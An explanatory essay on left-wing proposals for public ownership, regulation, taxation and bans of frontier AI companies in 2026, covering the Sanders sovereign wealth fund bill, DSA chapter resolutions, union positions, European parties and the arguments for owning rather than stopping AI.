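# Public Ownership and Public Regulation of AI: Why Parts of the Left Prefer Them to Rejecting AI, and How They Compare with Other Proposals

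## What are the options, and which left-leaning groups support which?

Public ownership and public regulation of AI are two kinds of proposals for bringing the companies that build AI under democratic control. Under public ownership, the state or another public body owns some or all of a company's shares, or runs its own AI service. Under public regulation, the company stays in private hands and the law limits what it may do. Supporters generally expect companies to keep building AI and want a say in how they do it. Others on the left would rather stop the technology, or at least keep it out of their schools, workplaces and organisations, though the two groups overlap.

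The companies at issue are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and a few others. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is listed on a stock exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the start of 2026, so ordinary savers could not buy their shares on an exchange.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, had already asked who gains from automation. In his office's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), Senate staff calculated that US productivity had risen by 150% since 1973 and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real wage had fallen by nearly $30 a week. On this view, AI could repeat the pattern faster. On 1 June 2026 Sanders proposed public ownership in an op-ed. Anthropic filed confidentially for a public share offering the same day (World Socialist Web Site,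 2026), and OpenAI, valued at more than $850 billion, was preparing its own. On 18 June Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S.4825 (the Sanders bill), which would put half of the largest US AI companies in public hands. Anthropic had gone public by early December, according to In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*.

A share offering puts a market price on a company and shows roughly how much its founders and early investors stand to make, which gives critics of concentrated wealth a specific figure to cite. In his *AI Accountability Agenda*, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed to valuations approaching or reaching $1 trillion and warned of windfalls for a small group of executives and investors. An offering also creates many new shareholders, and any later government that wanted a stake would have to deal with them.

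Job losses were the other source of pressure. *AI for Public Good, Not Private Profit* (2026), by the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers of America (UE), reported that US employers cited AI more than any other reason for layoffs in March and April 2026. They cited it for 21,490 layoffs in April alone. Employers gave these reasons themselves, and some may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Markey's office collected polls from the spring in which 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 71% of Americans thought it was advancing too quickly. Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, brought the debate to towns where people had never thought about AI policy. Seven in ten Americans oppose having one in their community, according to Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026).

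### The options

The proposals run from light to heavy state involvement in the company:

- Liability: a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct causes. The state writes the rule and runs the courts, and injured people do the rest by suing. Money changes hands only after somebody has suffered harm, though the prospect of paying may make a developer careful beforehand.
- Competition law: rules that let the authorities block mergers, punish a dominant company for shutting out rivals and, in rare cases, break it up. The result is more private owners, with no public one among them.
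- Taxation: the state takes a share of the money and leaves the business alone. It can tax the developer's profits, its data centres, or the investors who sell their shares at a gain.
- Licensing: a rule that a developer needs official permission before training or releasing certain models. It is then up to the developer to show that a model is acceptable, where under liability it is up to the victim to show that it was not.
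- Public utility regulation: rules for a privately owned essential service that set its prices, duty to serve and quality. Americans know it from their electricity companies.
- A public option, also called public AI: an AI service that a public body builds or runs alongside private ones, much as a public broadcaster operates beside commercial channels.
- Partial nationalisation: the state takes an equity stake, meaning ownership of some of a company's shares, with a claim on its value and usually votes. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens, can hold the shares. The Sanders bill belongs here.
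- Full nationalisation: the state takes the whole company.

Some socialists prefer social ownership, in which workers, trusts, cooperatives or other public-purpose bodies own the company and the state is at most one owner among several. Social ownership can replace either form of nationalisation or exist alongside it.

Moratoriums and bans limit what can be built or used, regardless of who owns the company. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt, for example on building data centres, while a ban has no end date. Either can be narrow or broad. Some people want to forbid particular uses, such as chatbots that pose as companions for children, and others want to forbid superintelligence, AI more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. The word "ban" causes a lot of confusion in this debate because it can also mean an organisation forbidding its own members to use AI in its work. That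 is closer to a boycott than to a law, and it does not restrict what AI companies do with everyone else.

The list orders the options by how involved the state is in the company, which is a poor guide to how tightly it controls the technology. A licensing office that owned no shares could delay a product for a year, while a government that held half of a developer's shares without votes could not delay it at all.

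### Five tests

So the amount of state involvement cannot settle which option is best. Five questions do more to separate them.

The options differ in who can stop the release of a finished model that may be dangerous. Under licensing, an official has that authority by definition. Taxation leaves the decision to the company. Liability mostly does too, though the company may have to pay damages later. With an equity stake, the state's power to stop a release depends on how many votes its shares carry, how many directors it appoints, and whether those directors may put public safety ahead of profit.

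The options differ in who receives the money. Tax revenue goes to the treasury, returns from an ownership stake can go to a public fund or to every citizen, and damages from a successful lawsuit go to the people who were harmed. Licensing moves hardly any money. Two voters who agree on the facts may therefore rank the options in opposite orders if one worries most about inequality and the other about catastrophe.

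The options differ in how well they cover new and foreign developers. The frontier developers of 2030 may not be those of 2026, and a law that takes shares in a fixed list of companies would miss start-ups founded later. Congress also cannot transfer the shares of a company in China to an American fund. A rule about what anyone may sell in the United States covers more developers, but it is hard to enforce for models that people can download and run on their own machines.

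Public power over AI can be abused under either ownership or regulation. A government that owns a developer might use it to watch its critics, or might go easy on safety to protect its own dividends. Regulators can come to serve the industry they oversee, which is known as regulatory capture. People on the left have a particular reason to consider these risks in 2026, because a plain nationalisation would give the AI companies to the same government that runs the immigration agency ICE. At its August congress, the Socialist Equality Party, a small US Trotskyist party, complained that ICE was using AI to track and deport immigrants (World Socialist Web Site, *AI and the fight for socialism*, 2026).

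Most left-wing AI bills have poor prospects in Congress. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a national moratorium on new data centres in March 2026, Fortune (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. A measure that did pass could still fail in court, since companies facing the loss of half their shares would have every reason to sue.

### The Democratic Socialists of America

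The loudest calls to refuse AI have come from local chapters of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA). Weigel (2026), in *Democratic socialists rework platform as they step into spotlight*, put DSA's membership at more than 120,000 and described it as the largest socialist organisation in American history. DSA includes many political tendencies, and its chapters pass their own resolutions, so a vote in one city does not bind other chapters.

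Tech Action, the technology working group of the New York City chapter, acted first. On 23 January 2026 it voted 83% to 17% for a resolution on generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, sound or video. NYC-DSA Tech Action's *Creatives Before GenAI* (2026) prohibited using such models to create text, artwork, music or video for any DSA purpose, from social media posts to fundraising material and internal messages. The group's reasons were mostly about labour: developers had trained their models on artists' work without consent or payment, and had relied on badly paid workers abroad to label the data. It also cited the strain on electricity grids and the pollution around data centres, which it said fell hardest on Indigenous, Black and working-class communities.

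The exceptions are wide. Members may still use AI to check spelling and grammar, remove the background from a picture, caption a video, brainstorm, or get help with "tedious and routine tasks". The working group must also review the policy every year. The rule it adopted protects creative work and is fairly moderate, which may help explain the margin. The percentages come from a working group with a special interest in technology, so they are weak evidence of what the chapter's whole membership thinks.

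The New York resolution does not address who should own OpenAI. The same group has asked the state to do more about data centres. NYC-DSA Tech Action's *Data Centers* argued that communities would still have no power to refuse data centres even if two bills then before legislators passed, and it called for stricter measures such as a moratorium. It set aside whether ChatGPT is useful and objected to giving land, water, electricity and tax money to an industry that was replacing workers.

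Chicago went further, at least in the title of its resolution. At their convention on 6 June 2026, members of the Chicago chapter voted to "Ban Chapter AI Use and Resist AI Proliferation". Most of the letters that members had sent to the chapter's bulletin beforehand, in Chicago DSA's *Issue #8* (2026), were about the size and make-up of the executive committee. One member supported the AI resolution because people outside the chapter cared about AI but not about who sat on the committee. Students were booing graduation speakers who praised AI, the member wrote, and residents "deep in Trump Country" were packing local meetings to oppose data centres. The member argued that socialists could either help steer that movement or stay out of it. This argument is about political strategy, and it would hold even for someone who thought AI quite useful.

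After the resolution passed, another Chicago member defended it in Midwest Socialist's *Against AI* for a different reason, arguing that people learn by trying and failing, and that a political organisation needs members who have learned. The member had researched property-industry donations to local politicians for a rent control campaign, and conceded that an AI model would have produced the result much faster. But with a model, the member would not have asked strangers for help, read as widely, or gradually come to see how much power the industry held.

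The article then turns from the chapter to national policy, where the member finds many measures acceptable. The member wants heavy regulation or outright bans in fields including policing, medicine, education and decisions about benefits. Companies would have to let consumers choose whether to use AI. The member also wants moratoriums on new data centres and rules on copying people's work to train models. The government could tax AI companies at high rates, or the public could own the technology, decide how to use it and "reap the benefits". Agencies would need enough staff to enforce these measures.

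So a defender of the best-known AI ban on the American left, in one short article, also endorses a moratorium, regulation and taxation, and accepts public ownership. These positions are consistent, because a person can refuse to use a product and still hold a view on who should own its maker. A group's ban on AI at its own meetings therefore doesn't show where it stands on ownership. Data centre campaigns show the same mixture of positions. The Tucson chapter fought a large project in the Arizona desert, and Jacobin, a socialist magazine, presented such fights as a cause to combine with the demand for public power.

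DSA's national position is less clear. The organisation revised its programme in July 2026. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that attacked the revised version, a committee elected under the rules of the 2025 convention drafted it and the National Political Committee approved it. DSA presents AI as a grievance in the opening pages of *Workers Deserve More*. It says bulldozers are clearing land for data centres and detention camps, and complains that workers are promised "magical technology" while "the bosses lay us off and track our every move".

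The most relevant demand, which Cato quotes in order to rebut it, is to "Establish public ownership of the largest corporations and essential industries". It names no industry, but it would cover much of frontier AI because Alphabet and Microsoft are among the largest corporations, just as it would cover big banks and retailers. The demand is therefore a weak guide to the DSA's position on AI, and an even weaker one to what DSA politicians would do in office. Francesca Hong, a DSA member running for governor of Wisconsin, told Weigel that the national platform was "less of a concern for me", while Oliver Larkin, a congressional candidate in Florida, called it a "fair representation" of the organisation.

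Some groups further left firmly oppose rejecting AI. The Socialist Equality Party adopted its AI resolution unanimously. Delegates described popular hostility to AI as understandable, but called the belief that the technology itself is the enemy "a modern form of Luddism", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. They blamed the harms on private ownership, the profit system and the rivalry between nation-states, and quoted Leon Trotsky's 1927 remark that "the wage-slave can only be freed through the machine". The party is also critical of Sanders, and the World Socialist Web Site complained that he does not even call for nationalisation. In a piece on data centres and layoffs, a writer in Liberation News, the paper of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, similarly argued that workers have no say in what they build because they do not own the technology, and that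 AI could lighten their work under democratic control.

### Unions

Unions have more at stake than most membership organisations, and they disagree more sharply. UE is the clearest supporter of changing who controls AI. On 29 May 2026, three days before Sanders's op-ed, it called for "public and worker control" of AI and an end to its use in mass surveillance and war. It compared AI to the tractor and the cash machine, which employers could also use to replace people, and argued that AI could shorten the working day with no loss of pay if workers controlled it. UE did not say how workers and the public would gain control. "Public and worker control" could mean a state-owned company with workers on the board, a cooperative, or strong bargaining rights inside a private firm. These arrangements differ greatly in who could stop a release.

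The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), one of the two big teachers' unions, supports regulation and taxation. *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which the union adopted on 18 July 2026, calls for strong federal, state and local rules, a legal right to bargain over the purchase and use of AI at work, and binding limits on the energy, water and carbon of data centres. It also calls for a "substantial 'tech tax'" on large technology corporations, AI-driven profits, large automation systems and data centres to fund schools, retraining, pensions and health care.

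The AFT opposes AI tools that pupils use themselves in elementary schools, and wants a ban on companion chatbots until at least the age of 16. It also promises to defend workers who refuse unsafe or untested systems that an employer adopts without consulting them. Yet it promotes its own National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers to use AI in class. Its resolution commits it to fight for workers to have "ownership, bargaining power and democratic participation" in decisions about technology. The resolution doesn't propose a public stake in any developer, so "ownership" here seems to mean a say in workplace decisions more than shares in a company.

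The AFL-CIO, the national federation, takes an even milder position. It assumes that employers and legislators will introduce AI, and presents its Workers First Initiative on AI as a blueprint for doing so in a way that benefits working people. Its technology institute also helped lead 40 organisations in a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for warning about extreme risks from AI, signed afterwards. Worker protection is one of the few demands on which labour groups and groups concerned with extreme AI risks already cooperate.

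Construction unions have a direct interest in data centres because their members build them, while other unions' members want to stop them. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* reports that the construction union federation, North America's Building Trades Unions, has formed partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft to build facilities and train workers. It puts data centres at 2.3% of all US construction spending. Google told Fortune (2026) that union members do most of the work on its data centres, and pointed to its $10 million grant to a union-backed training programme for electricians. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) says blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides, but argues that construction workers could use their position to demand more from AI companies on safety, job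 protection and the sharing of profits.

A moratorium on data centres immediately takes work away from electricians and pipefitters, while a tax or a public stake does so only if it makes the companies build less. So a coalition that includes the building trades will find it much easier to agree on who should profit from AI than on whether to build it.

### Democrats and the Working Families Party

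Markey's agenda is a good example of what a left-wing Democrat proposes when public ownership isn't under consideration. It includes at least one bill each on workers, children, civil rights, health care, data centres and wealth. The No Robot Bosses Act would bar employers from relying primarily on automated systems for hiring, firing and promotion, and would let workers appeal to a human being. The Right to Override Act would protect nurses and doctors who disagree with an AI recommendation. The AI Civil Rights Act would require developers to get independent bias audits before releasing an algorithm that makes important decisions about jobs, schooling or health care.

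Two of the bills come close to options on the list above. One would require each data centre to obtain a federal certificate of public interest, confirming that it meets energy, environmental and economic standards. This would license the building rather than the AI model running in it. The other, the Equal Tax Act, would tax investment income at the same rate as wages for people earning more than $1 million. It would raise taxes on these investors' gains from Anthropic or OpenAI, just as it would on their gains from a supermarket chain. The public would receive revenue but no voting rights in the companies. Markey's programme covers in detail how employers, hospitals and insurers use AI, but it has little on frontier developers and gives no one general authority to stop the release of a dangerous model.

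The Working Families Party, a small party that mostly backs progressive Democrats, proposes finding new jobs for people who lose work to AI. Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026) reported in April that its plan, which more than two dozen Democratic candidates and representatives endorsed, would place people in union jobs instead of paying them a direct cash dividend. Markey, Senator Elizabeth Warren, and Representatives Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal all supported the platform, according to NOTUS. A jobs programme involves neither regulation nor public ownership of AI. It deals with AI's effect on employment, and either a tax or a public fund could finance it. It competes with proposals for an AI dividend because it assumes that people who lose their jobs want other work more than a cash payment.

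The usual Democratic position in Congress is still to support safeguards. When House Democrats set up an AI commission, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) urged them in March to strengthen labour rights and access to collective bargaining.

Sanders has supported proposals across the whole range. The data centre moratorium that he and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March would end once Congress had passed certain laws. ArcaMax reported that one of these would have the federal government review AI products before release, and another would ensure that workers share in the economic gains. The moratorium was thus partly a way to force Congress to adopt something close to licensing. Sanders's bill for public shares followed three months later, so neither bill alone shows his full position.

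### Europe

European left-wing parties face a different problem because the leading developers are American, and a German government, for example, cannot take a half stake in OpenAI. Perhaps for that reason, these parties added public ownership to their programmes late and gave it little prominence.

Germany's Die Linke, the party to the left of the Social Democrats, called in its 2025 federal election manifesto for the benefits of AI, automation and robotics to be "shared fairly". Kayser-Bril, in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, found the line at the very bottom of the 60-page document. Tobias Woelki, an elected official of the party who works on digital policy, told him that the party had concentrated on discrimination by algorithms, automated management and surveillance because voters found these issues more tangible. Woelki said that over the previous two years the party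 had also turned its attention to ownership and power. The Social Democrats, by contrast, dropped a statement from their 2024 manifesto that digital productivity gains should lead to shorter working hours when they campaigned in 2025.

Kayser-Bril also asked Alex Williams, who had co-written a well-known left-wing book in favour of full automation ten years earlier, what that programme would now require. Williams said the people would have to control and direct the technology, "presumably via the state or a supranational institution". Kayser-Bril found this less radical than it sounds, because European states controlled radio and television from the 1920s to the late 1980s. But he doubted that generative AI was worth having, and suggested that owning it might be more like owning nuclear waste than a power station. He doubted it partly because he thought AI could not replace human workers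 on any meaningful scale, an opinion that was common on the left but has become much harder to hold.

Other European bodies ask for regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Control* (2026), the European Committee of the International Union of Socialist Youth accepts that AI could reduce inequality and demands strict democratic regulation. In *Digital Transition*, the workers' group of the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, asks for a directive regulating AI at work and a ban on biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing.

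In Britain, the debate in and around the Labour Party centres on the country's dependence on the United States. *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, an opinion article published by LabourList in April 2026, praised Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez for taking public fears seriously but warned Labour not to copy them. It argued that Britain sells services to the world and relies on American technology investment, so by resisting AI it would lose both the economic gains and any influence over the companies. It called for Labour to redistribute the gains, protect workers from sudden job losses and push AI companies to cut their emissions. This is one contributor's view, not party policy. The proposal also leaves a gap, because a government that must not upset American investors will find it awkward to tax them.

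In *Who owns the future?* (2026), Tom Darling treated the same dependence as a question of ownership. He grouped AI with energy, water, housing, transport and care, essentials for which British households pay what he called a "privatisation premium". He linked that argument to the political economy of the Labour politician Andy Burnham. Darling had also used freedom of information requests to examine the government's flagship AI fund, and found that more than a third of the companies it backed were American-owned.

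## Why own AI rather than try to stop it?

Supporters of public ownership give six main reasons. Only one, that AI is useful, is a reason not to stop the technology. The other five are reasons to prefer a public owner to a private one, and they mostly appeal to people who already expect companies to keep building AI. The People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that defended the Sanders bill, similarly argued that people have to decide who should own AI unless they want to ban it outright, however much they dislike the technology.

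The six reasons also depend on different forecasts. The arguments about mass job loss and AI as a weapon depend on AI becoming very capable, while the bailout argument depends on investors losing a lot of money. Complaints about who supplied the training data and who makes the decisions hold in some form whichever forecast is right.

### Usefulness

Like the union UE, David Moscrop hopes AI could shorten working hours under different owners, by which he means cooperatives as well as state enterprises. He argues in Jacobin that AI's present owners will mostly use it to cut jobs and wages, so the left should try to take control of it rather than give it up.

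Moscrop borrows a distinction from Warren Brodey, a 1960s cybernetics researcher. "Augmentation" makes people more productive only while they have the device, whereas "enhancement" teaches them new skills. Moscrop expects private owners to favour augmentation, because workers without special skills are cheaper and easier to replace. Workers who controlled their own tools could choose enhancement instead.

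It is unclear whether AI is useful enough for this debate to matter. Moscrop called its productivity gains "a promise with mixed results". Customers seem more convinced. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, 47 times its level in early 2025. But sales don't settle the question. As the People's Policy Project pointed out, people also buy a lot of alcohol, and that doesn't make it a good use of land and workers.

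It is harder to show that a new owner would redirect the technology. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that investors are paying for AI to make skilled labour cheaper, and that nationalisation would not change this. A public fund that depends on an AI company's dividends gains when the company sells more software that replaces workers. Moscrop's argument therefore requires a public owner who will accept lower profits. A cooperative might, but a company that is still half private would find it difficult. Legislators could also redirect a private company by regulating it. AI's usefulness is therefore a weak argument for public ownership, though it is a good argument against a ban.

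### Inheritance

In his June op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that the public should own part of the AI companies because AI gets its abilities from the public's work. Developers trained their models, mostly without permission or payment, on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that people had produced over generations. When a public resource generates wealth, he argued, the public should share in it. He compared this resource to oil. Norway's oil fund is now worth more than $2 trillion, and Alaska has paid its residents annual dividends from oil money for decades.

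Critics say this argument would justify public ownership of much more than AI. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* objects that everything people create, including Sanders's three houses, builds on earlier human knowledge. Ritz (2026), writing from the centre-left in *Liberals Must Oppose Nationalizing AI*, asks how anyone knows that the government would stop at AI. Truth on the Market's *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* adds that public data does not create public ownership, because the data gets its value from developers' technical and commercial judgement.

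A decent answer to the point about houses is that an architect learns from earlier buildings, whereas an AI developer copies millions of particular works and gets a worse product without them. *Sharing the Algorithm*, in which the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a tax payable in shares before Sanders did, cites a study in which Norwegian language models performed better when their training data included copyrighted works. Their *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* goes further and calls the models "worthless" without the public's data. But the models would be just as worthless without chips or engineers, and chip makers are paid a price for what they supply, not given half of the company. That leaves open what a fair price for the public's contribution would be.

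Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the best-known payment so far, covers about 500,000 pirated books at roughly $3,000 each. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that there are over a billion websites and suggest that similar claims against the whole industry could conceivably exceed a trillion dollars. I put little weight on that figure because the settlement was over pirated books, not public web pages.

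Even if the estimate were right, the money would belong to the people who wrote the material, and many of them live outside the United States.

RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) separates these claims. People whose work trained a model would get "data equity", a stake based on how much their contribution improved it. Society would get a separate stake because it bears AI's risks. A 2021 internal Anthropic memo, which became public in the copyright case, proposed something like data equity. It suggested paying data producers a fraction of a model's profits, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the idea in the margins. No AI company has built such a scheme because, according to RadicalxChange, none can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free.

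Royalties would be the more familiar remedy, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that nobody keeps a register of who wrote what on the web. They add that a low rate would give creators almost nothing, while a high one would favour companies as rich as Google. A US royalty on digital audio recorders, which covers mostly obsolete equipment, distributes less than $1 million a year. These are fair practical reasons to pay the public collectively. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also complain that royalties would do nothing for a truck driver who loses work to AI, but this has little to do with training data.

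If developers took from a common stock of knowledge, open access would be another way to give something back, by letting everyone use the resulting models. Perhaps the nearest example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public institutions built with appropriately licensed data. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, praised its transparency but conceded that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest commercial models. Open access would also bring in no money, and rival companies could use the models too.

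The inheritance argument therefore supports some kind of payment, but it doesn't favour shares over royalties or justify the figure of 50%. It still applies if AI falls short of expectations, because a company that copied a novel without permission may owe the novelist money even if its model fails. A royalty would then pay something, but shares in the failed company would not.

### Distribution

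Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages. If AI does their work, more of the income goes to the AI's owners, and people who own no shares lose out. Senator Sanders's office calls AI that does people's work "artificial labor". Public ownership would give people without shares a claim on the income it produces. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, July 2026) discusses a sovereign wealth fund as a possible answer.

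Shares have an advantage here because they are worth most when AI has the largest effect. Bearer-Friend told GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* that the fund would be worth a lot if AI had a substantial economic impact. The fund would work like insurance, because if AI had little impact, the fund would be worth little but fewer people would have lost their jobs.

A public fund works as insurance only if the companies it owns shares in make the profits, and they may not. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argued that the best models perform much alike, and that open-source and Chinese competitors lag by only a few months and give their models away. They were explaining why the companies might fail, but the same point creates a problem for the distribution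 argument. If competition makes AI cheap, much of the gain from replacing staff will go to the banks, hospitals and shops that use it, or to their customers, so the public could own half of OpenAI and still miss most of the money.

In *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 4*, Exley avoids this problem by proposing to extend public ownership to most of the economy. He argues that people without wages can't buy anything, and that taxing companies to pay everyone a basic income would fail because private owners would keep some of the money each time it circulated. He says only a 100% tax on profits would prevent this, and that such a tax would end capitalism anyway.

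Exley's arithmetic here is wrong, because the money doesn't run out. Suppose automated companies produce $100 billion of goods a year and their owners receive all the income. A 40% tax gives the public $40 billion to spend. The companies produce and earn another $100 billion the next year, so the same tax raises another $40 billion. The owners spend or invest the remaining $60 billion. If they hoard it instead, demand may fall short, but the government can raise the tax or spend more. The result may still be very unequal.

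Redistribution doesn't require ownership. The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar published on his website, proposes using taxes on AI to fund a mass employment programme. Public shares in AI companies may still be better in some respects. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that young technology companies can go years without paying income tax because they make losses. RadicalxChange argues that politicians can cancel a cash payment more easily than they can take away a stake.

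In Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, Ben Burgis also argues from fairness. If technology executives are right that their products will destroy huge numbers of livelihoods, he says, they can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, has said he is concerned that displaced workers could form an "underclass". The argument is a good reply to Amodei, but it is less convincing as a reply to a nurse who never predicted such losses and whose pension fund bought Anthropic shares. It also depends on the executives being right, because if their forecast turns out to be sales talk, those livelihoods will not have been destroyed.

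According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Alex Karp, who heads the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry that both takes white-collar jobs and mistreats the military should expect to be nationalised.

### Bailouts

Dustin Guastella's case for public ownership, in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the possibility that AI is the biggest speculative bubble of all time. Investors planned to put about $700 billion into the industry in 2026, and AI stocks made up roughly a third of the stock market. A crash could drag down the rest of the economy, and the government would face pressure to rescue the companies. Guastella argues that if taxpayers bear the losses, they should own the companies they rescue, and that a rescue should not repeat the mistakes of 2008.

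The terms of the 2008 rescues varied a lot. Most banks that took public capital gave the Treasury preferred shares, which paid a 5% dividend for the first five years and carried no ordinary voting rights. Larger banks also gave it warrants, or rights to buy ordinary shares later at a set price. The insurer AIG received an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve, and the government took 79.9% of the company. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the Treasury got about 61% of the new company. The government eventually made about $23 billion on AIG and lost more than $10 billion on General Motors.

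Guastella's complaint fits the banks best, since the public took a large risk for a modest return and almost no control. The government did become the majority owner of AIG and General Motors, but it then sold its shares. For a rescue to lead to lasting public ownership, its terms would have to require it.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders also want a takeover, but because they think the companies could be worthless to investors and still valuable to the public. Frontier models cost a lot to train and lose their value within months, yet the products are "doing a lot of good in the world". If the companies fail, they want the government to turn them into national laboratories overseen by Congress, while public utilities run the computers. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and staff would move to civil service pay.

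Two months earlier, the same writers had preferred other measures to the senator's plan for a half stake in AI companies. They warned that a government with a financial interest in these companies would remove regulations and encourage people to use AI whether or not it was suitable. Opposing that plan is compatible with supporting a public laboratory, because the laboratory would have no share price to protect. Funding it would be difficult. By their figure, Congress manages about $200 billion of research and development across all fields, less than a third of what investors planned to spend on AI in 2026. They hope to save money by ending competing companies' duplicate training runs.

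The government could also refuse to rescue anyone, as AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* recommends. This is more realistic for AI developers than it was for banks, because a bank failure can freeze payments, while a bankrupt developer leaves behind models and data centres that somebody else can buy. Its lenders might still be in trouble, though. The public already carries some of the risk through tax subsidies for data centres and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant for Microsoft. In November 2025, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer had talked about a government "backstop" for its purchases of chips and other equipment.

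All this supports taking shares in return for public money, which is different from taxing them away beforehand. But the timing matters. Fortune called a government stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer", but noted that the Sanders plan would at least collect the shares before further losses. This is the only one of the six arguments that gets stronger if AI disappoints investors.

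### Power

Sanders also objects that a handful of billionaires are deciding the future of AI "with virtually no democratic input". People should have a say in decisions that change their lives, and AI will change everyone's. Voting shares and board seats would give the public that say. A 50% stake makes more sense for this purpose than as payment for training data, because Sanders wants the public to have as many board seats as the other owners. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mused that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

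The People's Policy Project argues that a government can act faster and in more detail as an owner of AI companies than by passing laws to regulate private ones. President Trump used his power over the Tennessee Valley Authority, a state-owned electricity company, to stop it from outsourcing some IT jobs. He also used a special government share in U.S. Steel to stop it from closing a plant in Illinois. A new law or rule might have taken years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that owners have direct access to information and can step in before harm occurs. These are real advantages, although neither of Trump's interventions concerned a dangerous product.

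The state may not need to own shares in a company to impose blunt decisions on it. The Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline without owning any of the company. The People's Policy Project cited this case against the economist Dean Baker, who had asked why any progressive would want to give Trump more power. It replied that Trump already has power over private companies and has done little with the state-owned ones. That record is only mildly reassuring, because a president has far fewer chances to abuse Amtrak and the Postal Service than a company that holds millions of people's private conversations with a chatbot.

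The kind of stake matters too. According to the World Socialist Web Site, Trump said his administration had spent over a year negotiating its own stake in OpenAI. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such a deal to give the government non-voting shares or a right to some of the revenue.

The power argument still partly holds if AI disappoints, because even mediocre AI can be used to decide who gets a job interview. But it isn't a reason to prefer public ownership to a ban, since a congressional moratorium would also take the decision away from the executives and would be just as democratic.

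### Danger

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. On this view, private companies should not own frontier AI for the same reason nobody would let them own nuclear arsenals. Ackerman cited the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

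Ackerman also attacked a draft bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would let regulators block the release of a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman described this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not by itself make smaller harms legal.

Many readers thought Ackerman was asking for a bailout. Three days later, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. A reader had pointed out that France paid large sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s, which helped explain the confusion. Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national security.

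Ackerman first suggested this in November 2025, arguing more cautiously that if AI is as important to national security as its owners claim, it is too important to leave to them. That argument works against the executives even if they are exaggerating. The October 2026 version works only if the danger is real, because otherwise there is no weapon to seize, and Ackerman himself wonders whether the companies are building "an extinction machine or simply engaged in now-routine fraud".

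Even if the danger is real, it may justify a ban rather than public ownership. Governments keep nuclear weapons under their own control, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from having biological weapons at all. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate might well want the state to stop the work rather than take it over. To argue for public ownership, Ackerman must also assume that the state would be a safer owner than the companies.

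A recent dispute casts doubt on that premise. In February 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the same law against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A private owner was restraining the state, and if the Pentagon had owned the company, there would have been no private owner to refuse. Ackerman hopes to persuade a resurgent left to take over the industry, but later governments would inherit control of whatever the left had taken over.

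## How would the Sanders bill put half of each company in public hands?

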